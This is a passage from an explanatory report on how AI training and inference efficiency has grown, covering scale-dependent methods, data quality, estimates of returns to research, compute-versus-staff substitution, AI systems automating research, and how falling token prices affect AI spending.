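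They then extended all these relationships to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a notable training run in 2023. Because the gains multiply, the last column of the table compares their logarithms.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of model and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and smaller improvements | 2.6 | 12% |
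| All changes | 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. The 3,360-fold gain over these 11 years, or about 2.1-fold a year, is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate. Better data, untested improvements or errors in the exponents could explain the difference. The gain over the same period is only about 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year, for a training run of 10^16 operations.

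### What this implies for investment

If the reconstruction is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady flow of inventions came from the growing benefits of two changes. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large models that all use the same methods. The models become about 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but don't improve at all when compared with a Transformer that lacks only the mixture-of-experts design.

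This kind of progress depends on the growth of training runs, so it would slow as soon as their growth slowed. If spending on training runs stayed constant while chips delivered 30% more computation per dollar each year, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would grow by only about 11% a year, according to the formula above.

However, larger runs don't reduce the computation needed to reach existing levels of performance. Training a small Transformer takes the same computation no matter how large other companies' runs become. The saving grows only for more capable models, and it is measured against LSTMs that nobody would train at that size. Scale-dependent methods therefore make better models affordable but do little to lower the price of last year's performance.

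Spending could also help researchers discover such methods. A method that helps only in large runs may look useless, or even harmful, in a small experiment. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) points out that larger experiments also make good methods easier to recognize. If nobody had invented the Transformer until now, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so clearly at today's scale that researchers would almost certainly notice.

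Other methods may depend on scale too. Gundlach and colleagues treated the mixture-of-experts gain as a constant factor of 2. Forethought cites one study that estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10^20. Their estimates differ, but both studies find that the gain increases with computation. If they are right, the share of progress that depends on scale is higher than 88%.

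### Doubts about the extrapolation

The weakest step is the extrapolation from small models to large ones. Epoch AI's newsletter notes that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 operations, about five orders of magnitude below the largest runs the researchers extrapolated to. Over that range, a small error in the exponents produces a very large error in the estimated gain. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the measured result at 10^16 operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of the paper gave a total above 20,000, partly because it extended to larger runs. Both the newsletter and Forethought rely on figures from that version.

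The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because developers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers, while few have tried to scale up LSTMs. Better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. The researchers did try an LSTM with two layers instead of one, but it performed worse.

The study also stops in 2023 and covers only pre-training, so it leaves out most of what developers have worked on recently. The newsletter's author observes that AI capabilities rose over the previous year while training computation grew little. Scale-dependent methods can't easily explain that, and the author thinks better data is a more likely cause.

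### Data and engineering

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) supports the idea that data matters a great deal. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his coauthor took one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on different combinations, using up to 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Newer data reduced the computation needed 12-fold, and newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Updating both reduced it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, which is less than the 44-fold that multiplying the separate gains would give.

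The advantage of better data may shrink in larger runs. A small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, but a large one needs so much text that strict filtering would leave too little. Forethought cites a paper that found filtering helpful in small runs and counterproductive with enough computation. Patel and Han add that training can become unstable or run out of memory as models grow, so the main value of newer recipes may have been to make large runs possible, a benefit their measure does not count.

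Better data is a different kind of progress from better algorithms. Most of the collections Patel and Han tested were selected from the same archive of web pages. The gains from selecting more carefully are limited, so further progress may require new text.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, also concludes that the core methods have improved slowly. Byrnes estimates that changes to the learning algorithm since 2018, other than the Transformer, have improved efficiency less than 10-fold, or about 30% a year. The estimate comes from an informal synthesis that relies heavily on the work of Gundlach and colleagues, and Byrnes disclaims expertise in training language models.

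Byrnes puts engineering improvements in a separate category because a company can't use more than 100% of its chips' capacity. These improvements can also lead people to count the same progress twice, because rapid investment creates some of the waste that engineers later remove. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips and drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. If engineers bring it back to 60%, the company may record a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency. But each chip does only as much useful work as it did before the expansion, and the company has already counted the extra chips as growth in computation.

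Byrnes suspects that this kind of double-counting explains part of Amodei's estimate that efficiency improves about fourfold a year, or 16,000-fold over seven years. But Amodei has seen far more unpublished research and may be including gains from data that Byrnes counts separately.

Byrnes accepts that inference costs have fallen about threefold a year and attributes most of the decline to distilling ever stronger large models into small ones. If so, spending on the largest models lowers the cost of existing capabilities, even if training methods hardly improve.

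### Retraining GPT-2 on a small budget

OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, is a useful benchmark because hobbyists can now afford to train a model as good. Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, compares the cost of training the original with that of training a slightly better model today:

2019: 32 processors × 168 hours × $8 an hour = about $43,000

2026: 3.04 hours × $24 an hour for eight H100 chips = about $73

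The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, which Karpathy puts at roughly 2.5-fold a year in a post quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). The drop reflects cheaper computation as well as better methods and data.

Cunningham and colleagues write that algorithmic progress cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Their source appears to be an analysis by Whitfill, one of Cunningham's co-authors. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, Whitfill estimated a 707-fold speedup on fixed hardware. That is about 2.5-fold a year, about the same as Karpathy's figure, but the match is a coincidence because Karpathy's figure includes gains from better hardware and Whitfill's doesn't.

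Byrnes offers a plausible breakdown of Karpathy's figure, though not a measured one:

6 (cheaper computation) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (engineering) × 8 (data) = 600

Excluding cheaper computation, the gain is 100-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Gundlach, 2026) estimates that computation became 11 times cheaper between 2019 and 2024, which would reduce the gain to 55-fold, or 1.8-fold a year. That estimate uses a peak speed for the H100 that applies only when the chip can skip zeros. Ordinary training can reach at most half that speed, and correcting for this brings the hardware gain close to Byrnes's sixfold.

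Whitfill's 707-fold speedup also has two parts. According to METR, Whitfill and Gundlach both find that the number of operations needed fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or roughly 30- to 40-fold in total. The rest of Whitfill's figure, around 20-fold, comes from getting more operations per second out of the same chips, for example by calculating with 16-bit numbers. Gundlach finds only about a twofold gain from this part, for a total of 75-fold. The difference may arise because code from 2019 makes very poor use of an H100, so updating it counts as a large gain in methods even though the update partly adapts old software to new hardware.

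In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, contestants use eight H100s to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as they can. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. At Karpathy's rental price, the cost of a run fell from $18 to less than 60 cents.

Many of the early records behind this 31-fold speedup in under two years applied improvements that researchers had already published, because the contest began with a design much like the original GPT-2. METR sorted the records by the origin of the main idea. Imported ideas sped up training 6.7-fold, adapted ideas 3.0-fold, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year. The records leave out failed attempts, so the total effort behind them is unknown.

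Some inventions from the contest have proved useful in very large models. The best example is Muon, a method of adjusting a model's parameters during training, which the Chinese developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later used. Gundlach found that the contest's methods gave similar savings at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though slightly more in the smaller model. But some of the methods work only at one size. Karpathy found that the best settings for small models did not always suit larger ones.

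These projects show that training can become much more efficient without larger runs. But the contestants got most of their savings by using methods from a fast-growing research field, and they ran their models on chips that the AI boom helped pay for. Their low costs don't show how fast methods would improve if the whole industry had small budgets.

### How much computation past discoveries needed

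In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations in the pre-training of Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the computation used for the experiments in each innovation's original paper. Half of the innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, or with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2.

Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation. Most of these perform the same calculation more efficiently, so their inventors could check them without training a whole model. Some still required many chips for a short time. ZeRO, which spreads a model across many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

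The computation needed for the other innovations grew about 2.5-fold a year. Since computation per dollar rose about 1.3-fold a year, the cost of the experiments behind a typical innovation nearly doubled annually. Barnett projects that, if the trend continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, far fewer than a leading developer uses to train a model.

Barnett concludes that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow the search for better algorithms in rival countries. Researchers with fewer chips could also run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner. But the totals leave out failed experiments, which may account for most of the computation in research, and many of the later tests showing that an innovation still worked in large models. The totals also exclude the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

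The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, which account for most of the efficiency gains in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, required very different amounts of computing power. The original Transformer experiments ran on a single machine with eight chips and took 4 × 10^19 operations, about one eighty-thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's training run. The Transformer's advantage was already large at that size. The Chinchilla correction fixed a flaw in the advice of Kaplan and colleagues that mattered little until training runs became huge, and Byrnes notes that finding the flaw required a series of very expensive runs. More money might well have brought the Chinchilla correction sooner, but a shortage of chips probably did not delay the Transformer.

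## How much efficiency AI research buys

Training experiments can show which methods saved computation, but not how much research it took to find them. Economists estimate the returns to research, r, by comparing how fast efficiency and research have grown. Central estimates for AI mostly lie between 0.8 and 2, so efficiency has risen between 1.7-fold and fourfold with each doubling of cumulative research. These estimates don't show what extra money would buy. Much AI spending goes to serving customers rather than research. AI systems now do part of the research, though probably not yet enough to keep progress accelerating without more chips and staff.

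### Estimates of the returns to research

When efficiency and research both grow steadily, r is simply the ratio of their growth rates. Tadepalli puts efficiency growth at 0.92 log points a year, or about 2.5-fold, and staff growth at leading AI companies at 0.86:

r = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

The 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52. Doubling cumulative research makes AI 1.37 times as efficient at the lower end and almost six times as efficient at the upper end.

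Most of this uncertainty comes from the top of the fraction. Tadepalli averages four measures of efficiency growth. The fall in what it costs open-weight models to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, after removing the effect of better chips, gets half the weight. The other half is split equally between the computation needed to train language models, the computation needed to train image classifiers, and the part of the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues that doesn't depend on scale:

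1.17/2 + (0.99 + 0.92 + 0.09)/6 = 0.92

The value of r would be 1.36 with the first measure alone and 0.10 with the last alone. Disagreement about how fast AI is becoming more efficient therefore leads to disagreement about the returns to research.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) measures research in a field by the number of papers published. Tadepalli compares its results with a 2024 estimate for computer chess by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho.

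| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Leading AI companies (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Chess has the lowest estimate and the best data, because chess programs have ratings that show how they improved over time. For vision and language, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of progress for the whole period. But chess programs are the least like today's AI models. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 4, according to Tadepalli, so published estimates vary widely, apart from any doubts about the method.

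### Whose research, and which input

Staff numbers leave out the computation that researchers use, which costs more than their salaries. The table keeps efficiency growth at Tadepalli's 0.92 and changes only the measure of research.

| Measure of research input | Growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 1.23× | 4.4 |
| Staff at leading AI companies | 2.36× | 1.07 |
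| US spending on AI computing in 2025 | 2.4× | 1.05 |
| Physical computation for experiments | 3× | 0.84 |
| OpenAI's staff and computing spending, combined | 3.2× | 0.80 |
| OpenAI's computing spending | 3.7× | 0.71 |

The figure for US spending comes from Korinek and McKelvey and covers all AI computing, including the part that serves customers. Cunningham and colleagues assume the threefold growth in computation for experiments, based on the growth of the world's stock of AI chips. Developers don't publish how much computation their experiments use.

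Because computation keeps getting cheaper, measuring research in dollars gives a higher r than measuring it in physical computation. The dollar-based figure is more useful to an investor because it includes the benefit of cheaper chips. Physical computation is a better measure for judging whether ideas are getting harder to find.

The combined figure for OpenAI weights each input by its share of research costs. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computation makes up about two thirds:

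0.67 × 1.3 (computing spending) + 0.33 × 0.85 (staff) = 1.15 log points a year

With their own estimate of efficiency growth, 1.1 log points, r comes to 0.96.

The first row of the table gives a far higher value because staff across the whole sector grew by only 23% a year. Leading developers benefit from research that they don't pay for. For example, the residual connections in language models, which pass signals around a layer, owe much to earlier work on computer vision. Counting only the leading developers' own research leaves out such contributions. But counting the whole sector includes a lot of work unrelated to language models, and some outside ideas may fail in very large training runs. A sensible measure would lie between the two, but nobody knows where.

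### Why the ratio doesn't show cause and effect

The ratio has the same weakness as an experience curve: it would look just as steady if research had no effect on efficiency. Suppose that 0.3 of the 0.92 log points came from buying better data, and that developers would have bought it with any number of researchers. Research would then account for only 0.62 log points, and its true return would be:

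0.62 / 0.86 = 0.72

The observed ratio would still be 1.07.

Larger training runs can cause a similar error. If some methods save more computation as runs grow, part of the gain attributed to researchers comes from the larger runs, and the estimate of r is too high. Academic research, which the leading companies borrow, has probably grown more slowly than their own research, so leaving it out overstates the growth of research and makes the estimate too low. These errors could cancel out, but there is no reason to expect that.

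Progress also attracts money, and developers spend some of it on hiring researchers. The link between research and efficiency may therefore exist partly because good results lead to larger budgets.

The data also cover different periods. Tadepalli's staff figures begin in late 2022, the inference prices cover April 2024 to November 2025, and the other three measures of efficiency go back to about 2012. If research takes a year or two to improve efficiency, the recent surge in hiring has not yet had its full effect. The formula also assumes that efficiency improved at a constant rate, although Ho and Whitfill think progress may have sped up when developers began training models to reason.

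Ho and Whitfill conclude that researchers would learn more from experiments than from further statistical analysis of this kind. A developer could give research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and compare their efficiency gains. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that varies the amount of AI labor instead of human labor. Even that would be expensive, and fully testing whether new methods work at the frontier would require a frontier-scale training run, which few organizations can afford.

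### Whether computation can replace researchers

Experienced researchers are harder to add than chips, so the effect of an investment boom on research depends on whether chips can substitute for researchers.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. If a company can easily replace staff with computation, it should use much more computation per employee when computation becomes cheaper relative to wages. They fitted this equation:

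ln(computation / staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of computation)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between computation and staff. A value of 2 means that when computation becomes 1% cheaper relative to staff, companies use 2% more of it per employee. At 0, companies need the two in fixed proportions, so extra chips are useless without extra people. Whitfill and Wu estimated 2.58, which implies that companies can easily substitute one for the other.

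Researchers may need to test ideas in models nearly as large as the ones their company releases, so progress could depend on the number of such experiments rather than the raw amount of computation. When Whitfill and Wu adopted this assumption and allowed for the growth of training runs, their estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

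An invented example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose wages stay constant while the price of computation falls to a tenth, and companies give each employee 100 times as much computation. Use has risen 100-fold in response to a tenfold change in relative prices, so:

σ = ln 100 / ln 10 = 2

Now suppose training runs have also become 100 times as large. Each employee can run only as many full-size experiments as before, and each experiment costs ten times as much, because it needs 100 times the computation at a tenth of the price per unit. Experiments have become much more expensive relative to staff, yet companies haven't cut the number per employee, so σ measured this way is 0.

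The data can't show which assumption is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computation, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation, a ratio The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of full-size experiments each company could run never changes in their data, and they warn that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong for this reason. Any change in the true ratio over the decade would distort both estimates, though a constant ratio other than a third would not.

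Their other data are also rough. The staff counts include people in sales and operations. Some wages come from company accounts, but the researchers had to estimate many others from job advertisements and salary websites. They also had to guess which chips each company used.

The two results differ greatly in practice. Suppose computation makes up two thirds of a developer's research costs, and the developer acquires ten times as many chips without hiring anyone. The standard formula implies that research input rises about 6.2-fold with an elasticity of 2.58, 4.6-fold with an elasticity of 1, and not at all with an elasticity of 0.

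The same question arises in reverse when AI systems supply the labor, because a company could then have almost unlimited researchers but a fixed number of chips. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay on this problem, considers an elasticity of about 0.83, slightly below the point at which the limit disappears. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up progress only about 30-fold. The figure follows from this formula, if labor and computation have equal weight and each starts at 1:

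research = (0.5 × labor^(−0.2) + 0.5 × computation^(−0.2))^(−5)

As labor grows without limit, the first term approaches zero, leaving 0.5^(−5), or 32. A 30-fold acceleration would still be enormous, but it could not continue without more chips.

Ho and Whitfill reach a more pessimistic result with an elasticity of 1. When only labor grows, they multiply the returns to research by labor's share of research costs, which they put at about a third. This lowers their estimate for language models from 1.89 to about 0.6 and brings their other estimates below 1 too. On these figures, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would make faster progress at first but would then slow down.

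Long-run data suggest that computation may have mattered less in the past. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025), two researchers compared US computing capacity with the output of AI research since the 1970s. Capacity doubled about every two years, while the numbers of AI papers and patents doubled only about every ten. To explain the gap, they gave computation a weight of 0.20, based on the share of output that research organizations don't spend on pay. Ten times as much computation then raises research output by only 58%:

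10^0.20 = 1.58

This weight is much lower than the two thirds that Ho and Whitfill use for OpenAI, partly because ordinary research organizations spend far more on people. Papers and patents are also poor measures of efficiency. Scores on AI benchmarks improved faster, and Douglas and Verstyuk's combined index doubled about every two and a half to three years. Still, the comparison is a warning that computing capacity can grow much faster than the research it supports.

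### How developers divide their spending

Researchers can't use chips that are answering customers' requests. Even the computation that companies label research and development (R&D) includes the final training runs that produce finished models. Denain and Wu separated these runs from the rest of R&D at three companies. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), they took total R&D computing costs from the prospectuses for the companies' initial public offerings. They estimated the cost of each final run from the number of operations, the speed of the chips and a rental price of roughly $1.50 to $3 an hour.

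| Company and period | R&D computing | Final training runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 90.4% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 77.4% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 87.7% |

"Everything else" is mainly experiments. The estimate for MiniMax depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's final runs would be about 12% of the total, close to the figures for the other two companies. The OpenAI figure is based on media reports, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

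These are shares of spending, not computation. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs because jobs fail, researchers stop to fix errors, and machines sit idle between tests. Research therefore accounts for a smaller share of the operations performed than of the spending.

Much of Anthropic's spending in 2025 went to other purposes. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $4.1 billion on computation for R&D and $2.7 billion on computation for customers, the latter based on reported revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%. Salaries and everything else made up the remaining $2.9 billion or so of total expenses. If final runs took between 10% and 23% of Anthropic's R&D computation, about the same range as at the three other companies, experiments and similar work cost roughly $3.2 billion to $3.7 billion, or 33% to 38% of the company's expenses.

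A computing budget can also grow much faster than the research within it. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computation in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. The 2025 budget was therefore about $17 billion. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* cites estimates that R&D took about half of OpenAI's computation in 2025, down from three quarters in 2024. Together with Denain and Wu's $5 billion for 2024, these figures imply:

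Total computing: $6.7 billion to $16.7 billion, or 2.5 times as much

R&D computing: $5 billion to $8.3 billion, or 1.7 times as much

The estimates come from different sources, so the exact ratios are unreliable. But the estimates show how easily a growing number of customers can take up new capacity. They also add to the doubts about r. If research computation grew only 1.7-fold, r would be about 1.8 (0.92 divided by the growth rate) instead of the 0.71 in the last row of the earlier table.

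Research is even smaller relative to total investment in AI. If OpenAI again gave half of its computation to R&D in 2026, and a tenth of that went to final runs, about $22 billion would be left for experiments and related work. This is about 2% of the $1 trillion that Goldman Sachs expects the world to invest in AI this year. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI rents much of its computation, the $1 trillion pays for equipment that will last several years, and other developers also do research. Even so, a forecast that treats all AI investment as research input would be far too optimistic.

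### What researchers report about their own productivity

People inside AI companies can see effects that don't appear in outside data, but their estimates vary widely. According to Cunningham and colleagues, technical workers in a 2026 METR survey said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff reported a roughly fourfold gain. Anthropic has said that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a weak measure of productivity, since AI can write long programs that add little.

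Such reports probably overstate the gains. Coding is only one part of research, and a scientist who finishes a program in an hour may still wait days for an experiment. In early 2025, a controlled study by METR found that AI tools made experienced software developers slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the result is weak evidence about today's models. However, no comparable trial supports the fourfold figure.

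These surveys cover AI's effect on workers, not the effect of money on progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both. The answers would be direct evidence on whether computation can replace researchers. If doubling either input alone achieved little but doubling both achieved a lot, developers would need to expand the two together.

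In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) expect that AI progress would slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many human researchers as today, or if they worked a tenth as fast. This is a rough judgment, but it draws on some inside knowledge, since OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic are among the co-authors. They don't estimate how much slower progress would be, or say whether spare chips could make up for some of the missing people.

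### AI systems as researchers

AI systems do a fast-growing share of research work. Chan and colleagues report that in March 2026 AI did 1% of Anthropic's R&D work on its own, with people giving only general oversight. By August it did 26%. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would speed up by 35%:

1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35

The actual gain could be higher because AI also helps people with the remaining 74%, or lower because people have to check and correct what AI produces.

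In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents finished 46% of the research tasks staff gave them in October that would take a person two to four hours, twice the rate in March. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to customers. The low rate for serving code matters for efficiency because improving that code is one of the most direct ways to make inference cheaper.

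The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. OpenAI's own cost is lower, but AI use has become a substantial research expense. Cunningham and colleagues note that the share of OpenAI's research computation devoted to AI coding tools grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. Estimates of r that count only staff omit this input. If AI use keeps growing quickly, those estimates will overstate how much staff contributed to efficiency gains.

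The larger question is whether faster progress can become self-sustaining, with no need for more chips or people. Cunningham and colleagues derive their threshold for this, a 15% gain in research productivity per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, from two estimates. Multiplying efficiency by 2.7, which is one log point, raises a model's score by about 6.5 points, and r is about 1. Those 6.5 points must then increase research by a full log point to produce the next gain of the same size:

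1 / 6.5 = 0.15 per point

They compare this with what developers have reported so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If research productivity rose fourfold over that range, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point added about 9%:

4^(1/16) = 1.09

With the gains in METR's survey, each point would have added only 2% to 4%.

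The threshold is as uncertain as r. If r is 1.89, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for language models, the threshold is about 8% per point, which the reported 9% would already exceed. If r is 0.71, the threshold is 22%. Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining is therefore more convincing if it rests on productivity reports being exaggerated than if it rests on 9% being less than 15%.

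Tadepalli's model is similarly inconclusive. When Tadepalli drew each input at random from its plausible range, progress became self-sustaining in 49% of cases. AI took over human tasks fast enough in 85% of cases, but efficiency improved fast enough in only 56%. The 49% isn't a probability, because it depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose, and the model leaves out the computation that experiments need.

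Other models put more weight on links between industries. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which progress in one field helps research in others. In the simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years if AI takes over all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors. This result depends on AI fully automating software research, which no developer has achieved.

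Even if AI does speed up efficiency gains, the acceleration could be short, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. AI may be much better at improving some parts of a system than others, particularly parts where a quick test shows whether a change works. Suppose a task has two stages that each cost $50, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The total falls from $100 to $55. Another tenfold gain in the same stage lowers the total only to $50.50, because the other stage still costs $50.

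Some steps also take a fixed amount of time. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can last three months or more, however quickly AI systems produce ideas for the next one. Developers can partly avoid the wait by repeatedly improving a finished model instead of training a new one. Chan and colleagues calculate that full automation of AI research would increase the pace of progress tenfold within about a year and a half if no such obstacles mattered and r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9.

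## How cheaper AI changes investment

Efficiency gains also influence how much companies invest. People use AI more when it gets cheaper, but total spending rises only if use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. For much of 2026 use grew by the larger factor, though by November the two factors were roughly equal on at least one large marketplace. Companies that foresee cheaper and better AI also invest before it arrives, so investment and efficiency can rise together even if the extra spending does little to improve efficiency.

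### When lower prices raise spending

Suppose customers spend $1 million a month on 100 billion tokens at $10 per million, and the price then falls to $2 per million. If they now buy 500 billion tokens a month, they still spend $1 million. If they buy 800 billion, they spend $1.6 million, and if they buy 300 billion, they spend $600,000.

Economists describe this response with the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is constant, a fivefold price cut has these effects:

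| Elasticity | Tokens bought | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2× | 0.45× |
| 1 | 5× | 1× |
| 1.5 | 11× | 2.2× |
| 2 | 25× | 5× |

People who expect cheaper AI to raise spending often cite the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the British economist William Stanley Jevons observed that coal consumption soared after steam engines became more efficient (Fortune, 2026). The comparable resource for AI is computation, so the paradox requires total computation to rise, not just token use. If better methods cut the computation per token fivefold and token use triples, total computation still falls by 40%. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) shows that when prices follow costs, the paradox requires a price elasticity of demand above 1.

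If providers cut prices only by accepting thinner profit margins, each extra token takes as much computation as before, so they need more chips even if their revenue falls.

An efficiency improvement is worth more when more is spent on computing. Each improvement therefore makes the next one more valuable if demand is elastic, because total spending rises as computing gets cheaper, and less valuable if demand is inelastic, because spending falls.

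### New uses or saturation

When DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models attracted attention in early 2025, many commentators predicted that AI companies would need fewer chips. An essay from Epoch AI argued that efficiency gains would instead raise spending on computation.

First, better methods make large training runs more worthwhile. Suppose a $1 billion run would produce a model worth $800 million to its developer. If a new method raises the model's value to $1.5 billion, the developer will spend money it would otherwise have kept. This effect is limited to methods that improve the largest models. Distillation mostly helps more companies match the performance of existing models.

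Second, cheaper AI can replace other inputs, especially labor. If a person charges $50 to check a document and AI would cost $100, a company buys no AI. Once the AI costs $20, the company may switch, raising its AI spending from nothing to $20 per document.

The essay does not base this conclusion on the Jevons paradox, which it describes as a misleading analogy. Most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency gains reduce energy use, even after people respond to the lower cost. The response also differs between markets. More efficient use of water has often increased total consumption, while better fuel economy in cars has mostly just saved money. For AI, the response depends on how easily it can replace other goods and services.

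The essay's evidence is that spending on AI computation rose more than a thousandfold while methods became more efficient. This shows that efficiency gains don't always reduce spending, but it doesn't show that they caused the increase. Models also gained new abilities in those years and investors became more enthusiastic, which could explain the increase instead.

The argument depends on people continuing to find valuable new uses for AI. Phones show what happens otherwise. People spent more on them as they spread and gained features, but a second phone adds little for someone who already has one. If nearly everyone had a chatbot good enough for routine tasks, a method that halved its computation would mainly reduce the number of chips needed. Spending on computing shrank relative to the US economy after 2000. The essay also considers the opposite extreme, in which AI can do all human work.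 US wages and benefits are about 60% of GDP, roughly 100 times the share that went to computing hardware when the essay appeared.

Fixed budgets can also limit spending before a market is saturated. In *Jevons Paradox in AI*, Dubach (2026) imagines a bank with $2 million to spend on reviewing contracts with AI. If the price falls tenfold, the bank can review ten times as many contracts, but the manager would struggle to justify a larger budget for a product that has just become cheaper. The vendor's token volume rises tenfold and its revenue stays the same.

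### Token use and spending in 2026

Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens in May 2024 and 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, about 330 times as many, according to company figures that Dubach compiled. These totals cover all of Google's products, including free ones. Use of the models Google sells to developers grew more slowly, from 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 to nearly 32 billion a year later.

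Spending has grown less than token use. The table combines figures for Ramp's business customers, from Tunguz's *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (2026), with figures for the marketplace OpenRouter, from EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026).

| Customers and period | Tokens | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp, January 2025 to November 2026 | 85× | 29× |
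| OpenRouter (paid use), early January to mid-November 2026 | 44× | 7.6× |
| OpenRouter (paid use), latest four-week comparison | 1.4× | 1.0× |

Tunguz, a venture capitalist, calculates elasticities of 4.3 for Ramp and 6.8 for OpenRouter from similar comparisons. These figures are far too high if much of the growth would have happened without price cuts. For example, if Ramp's customers would have used 30 times as many tokens even at the old prices, because models improved and more employees adopted them, their spending would have risen 30-fold. That is slightly more than it actually rose, so the price cuts would have reduced spending.

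Demirer and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model on OpenRouter at different prices. When a host charged 1% less, it processed about 1.1% more tokens. But some of the extra tokens came from rival hosts, so demand across the whole market must respond less to price. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, which can make customers look more sensitive to price than they are. The researchers conclude that price cuts are unlikely to raise total spending in the short run. They say the response could be stronger over several years, because companies need time to decide how to use AI.

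A price cut can raise one company's revenue while adding much less to the industry's. During a discount on two OpenAI models last summer, daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and use of Luna rose 13.8-fold, while use of the undiscounted Sol model rose only 1.1-fold, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. Most of the market share that OpenAI gained came from other developers.

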